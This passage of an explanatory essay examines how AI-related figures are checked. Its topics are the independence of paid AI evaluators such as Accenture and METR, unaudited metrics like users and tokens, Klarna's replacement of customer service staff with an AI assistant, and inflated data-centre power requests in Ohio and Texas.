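Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said in its October announcement that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is too big to need Anthropic's money, but it sells AI services to its own clients and has little to gain from bad news about a product it uses so heavily.

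Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding for evaluators would be better, but said that neither exists. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it also acknowledged that no standards cover what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone doesn't make a check worthless. But AI evaluators don't face the rules that auditors do. US law bans auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and an outside board inspects their work.

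METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free tokens. It has also tested DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement. But Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, has social ties to people at AI companies and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a building with people from AI labs.

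Gyges is right about the authority, since Anthropic could end the arrangement and a bank can't do that to its regulator. The charge that METR can't be critical fits its record less well, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's reports in May and November. Friendship may still make evaluators more willing to accept a company's assumptions or its reasons for redacting something, and readers wouldn't see that in the published reports.

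According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but an evaluator that knows a client might buy it one day has a reason to stay on good terms with that client.

### Figures that nobody outside checks

None of these evaluators examines how many customers a company has or what they pay.

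| Figure | Outside check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue of a listed company | Audit | Whether the sales will last |
| Run rate | Comparison with later accounts, if the company publishes any | The chosen period and formula |
| Benchmark score | Anyone with access can rerun it | Most scores, because few people do |
| Speed of AI research | METR, at Anthropic only | The redacted evidence |
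| Pretraining loss | None | The test data and the calculation |
| Users | Rough estimates from app data and surveys | The logs and the definition |
| Tokens | None | The total, and who or what generated it |

An auditor also needs a clear claim to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't yet make structured, standard safety claims that could be cleanly verified. User counts are simpler, and an industry body could define a weekly user much as the Audit Bureau defined a paid copy.

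Outsiders can't replace the companies for some kinds of information. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 developer reports with 248 later sources, mostly by third parties. The third parties covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but only developers could report reliably on costs, infrastructure and the working conditions of the people who label their data. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless customer adoption or legal compliance depended on them. Buyers and governments can therefore make disclosure a condition of contracts or regulation. A hospital that won't sign a contract without a metric's definition and a test log is more likely to get them than a researcher who simply asks.

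### A procedure for checking a figure

1. Find out exactly what the figure counts, what the total is divided by, and who produced it.
2. Work out what would have to be true of people, machines or money if the figure were right.
3. Look for a second source that doesn't get its data from the first.
4. Compare the figure with your own records, or run a trial.
5. Commit in stages, and start with whatever is cheapest to reverse.

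The first two steps take an afternoon, and the Commerce Department could have done both before it published UUNET's claim. A trial takes longer and is worthwhile mainly when a wrong decision would be expensive to undo.

### Restructuring around an AI product

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a useful case for organisations considering replacing staff. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. The company equated this to the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna was a customer, not the vendor, but it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to look efficient.

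The figure is plausible, though not comfortably so. It implies about 3,300 chats a month for each of the 700 agents. Klarna said customers had previously needed 11 minutes to resolve a problem. An agent who works 160 hours a month and takes one 11-minute chat at a time can complete about 870, so each of the 700 would have had to handle nearly four chats at once. Agents do handle several text chats at once, but the assistant may also have received easier chats.

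That possibility matters because two-thirds of chats may be much less than two-thirds of the work. Suppose the easy two-thirds take a person 6 minutes each and the hard third take 21 minutes. The average is 11 minutes, as at Klarna. An assistant that handles every easy chat perfectly saves

(2/3 × 6) / 11 ≈ 36 percent

of the staff's time. A company with 100 agents that read "two-thirds" and cut 67 posts would have 33 people left to do the work of 64.

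In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing on cost had lowered the quality of its service and that it was hiring people again. Klarna kept its AI assistant, and said later that year that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. So Klarna's claim about volume held up, but it turned out to still need people in customer service.

A company in the same position should send a random sample of its chats to the assistant for a couple of months and the rest to people. It can then count how many customers in each group come back with the same problem, which can't be learned from a vendor's average. It should measure staff time as well as the number of chats, for the reason above. It needs to repeat the trial when the vendor changes the model, since the old result applies to a product it no longer uses.

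If the trial goes well, the company can start by not replacing people who leave. If it has 100 agents and 30 percent of them leave each year, it would have 36 percent fewer agents in about 15 months without dismissing anyone. If the service got worse, it could start hiring again. Vocativ didn't have that option after it dropped all its written stories at once in 2017.

A company that worries its competitors will move faster has good reason to start the trial early instead of skipping it. Vendors' prices are falling and their models are improving, so a company that waits a few months will usually get a better product for less money.

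### Planning electricity supply

Electricity planners have a harder problem because power lines and power stations take years to build and last for decades. AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the Columbus area, stopped accepting new data-centre requests in 2023 because it couldn't supply them all. By 2025 companies had asked it for about 30 gigawatts.

Companies' requests to utilities for power can overstate demand. A company can ask several utilities to supply the same data centre and then build it in only one place, so the total counts some projects more than once, just as OpenAI's weekly user total counts some people more than once. A company may also request more power than it expects to use, in case it grows. The utilities that report these totals have an interest in high figures, since regulators generally let them earn a return on what they build.

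The total is also implausible. American data centres used about 180 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, which is an average of about 21 gigawatts. If the new sites in Ohio ran at 60 percent of the power they had requested, they would use 18 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the country's data centres used in 2024. That much demand in one utility's territory is unlikely, though not impossible in the long run.

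In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission approved terms that require large new data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. AEP Ohio then reported that requests had fallen from 30 gigawatts to 13. If 13 gigawatts is right, the earlier total overstated demand by a factor of about 2.3. But some of the missing 17 gigawatts were probably genuine projects that moved to cheaper states, and some of the remaining 13 may never be built. The terms worked as a check because they made exaggerated requests expensive, which an audit of the request forms could not have done.

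Texas offers a second source. Its grid operator, ERCOT, found in 2025 that the forecasts it had received from local utilities implied a peak of 218 gigawatts by 2031, when the record was about 86. It cut the forecast to 145 gigawatts, partly because past data centres had drawn only about half of the power they had requested. Other planners can make the same comparison with their own meter readings. For each request of size *R*, with a probability *b* that the company builds the site and a share *d* of the requested power that it would draw,

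expected load = Σ(*R* × *b* × *d*).

With 13 gigawatts of requests, a 70 percent chance of construction and a draw of 50 percent, the expected load is about 4.6 gigawatts. The 70 percent is a guess, and planners should try other values. The projects also aren't independent. If AI revenue disappoints, many companies will cancel in the same year, so the actual load could be far below 4.6 gigawatts.

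AI developers' token totals can't replace this calculation, because the energy used per token changes quickly. Alphabet's traffic grew 40 percent in three months, a rate that would nearly quadruple it in a year. But Google said in 2025 that the energy used by a typical Gemini text prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. That figure is also vendor-reported, and it covers short prompts, not the long agent tasks that generate so many tokens. A planner could forecast a shortage from the traffic trend alone, or a collapse in demand from the efficiency trend alone.

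Planners can commit in stages, as telecoms companies sensibly did when they laid spare fibre and left the expensive equipment for later. Choosing routes, buying land and getting permits cost relatively little and take a long time, so an agency can begin them based on a forecast. It can wait for signed contracts with guaranteed payments before it pays for new power stations. If it waits, a genuine data centre may go elsewhere and take its jobs and taxes with it. Building too soon leaves households and other businesses paying for equipment that nobody needs. Even Ohio's terms remove only part of that risk, since a data centre's obligation lasts up to 12 years and a power line can last 40 or more.
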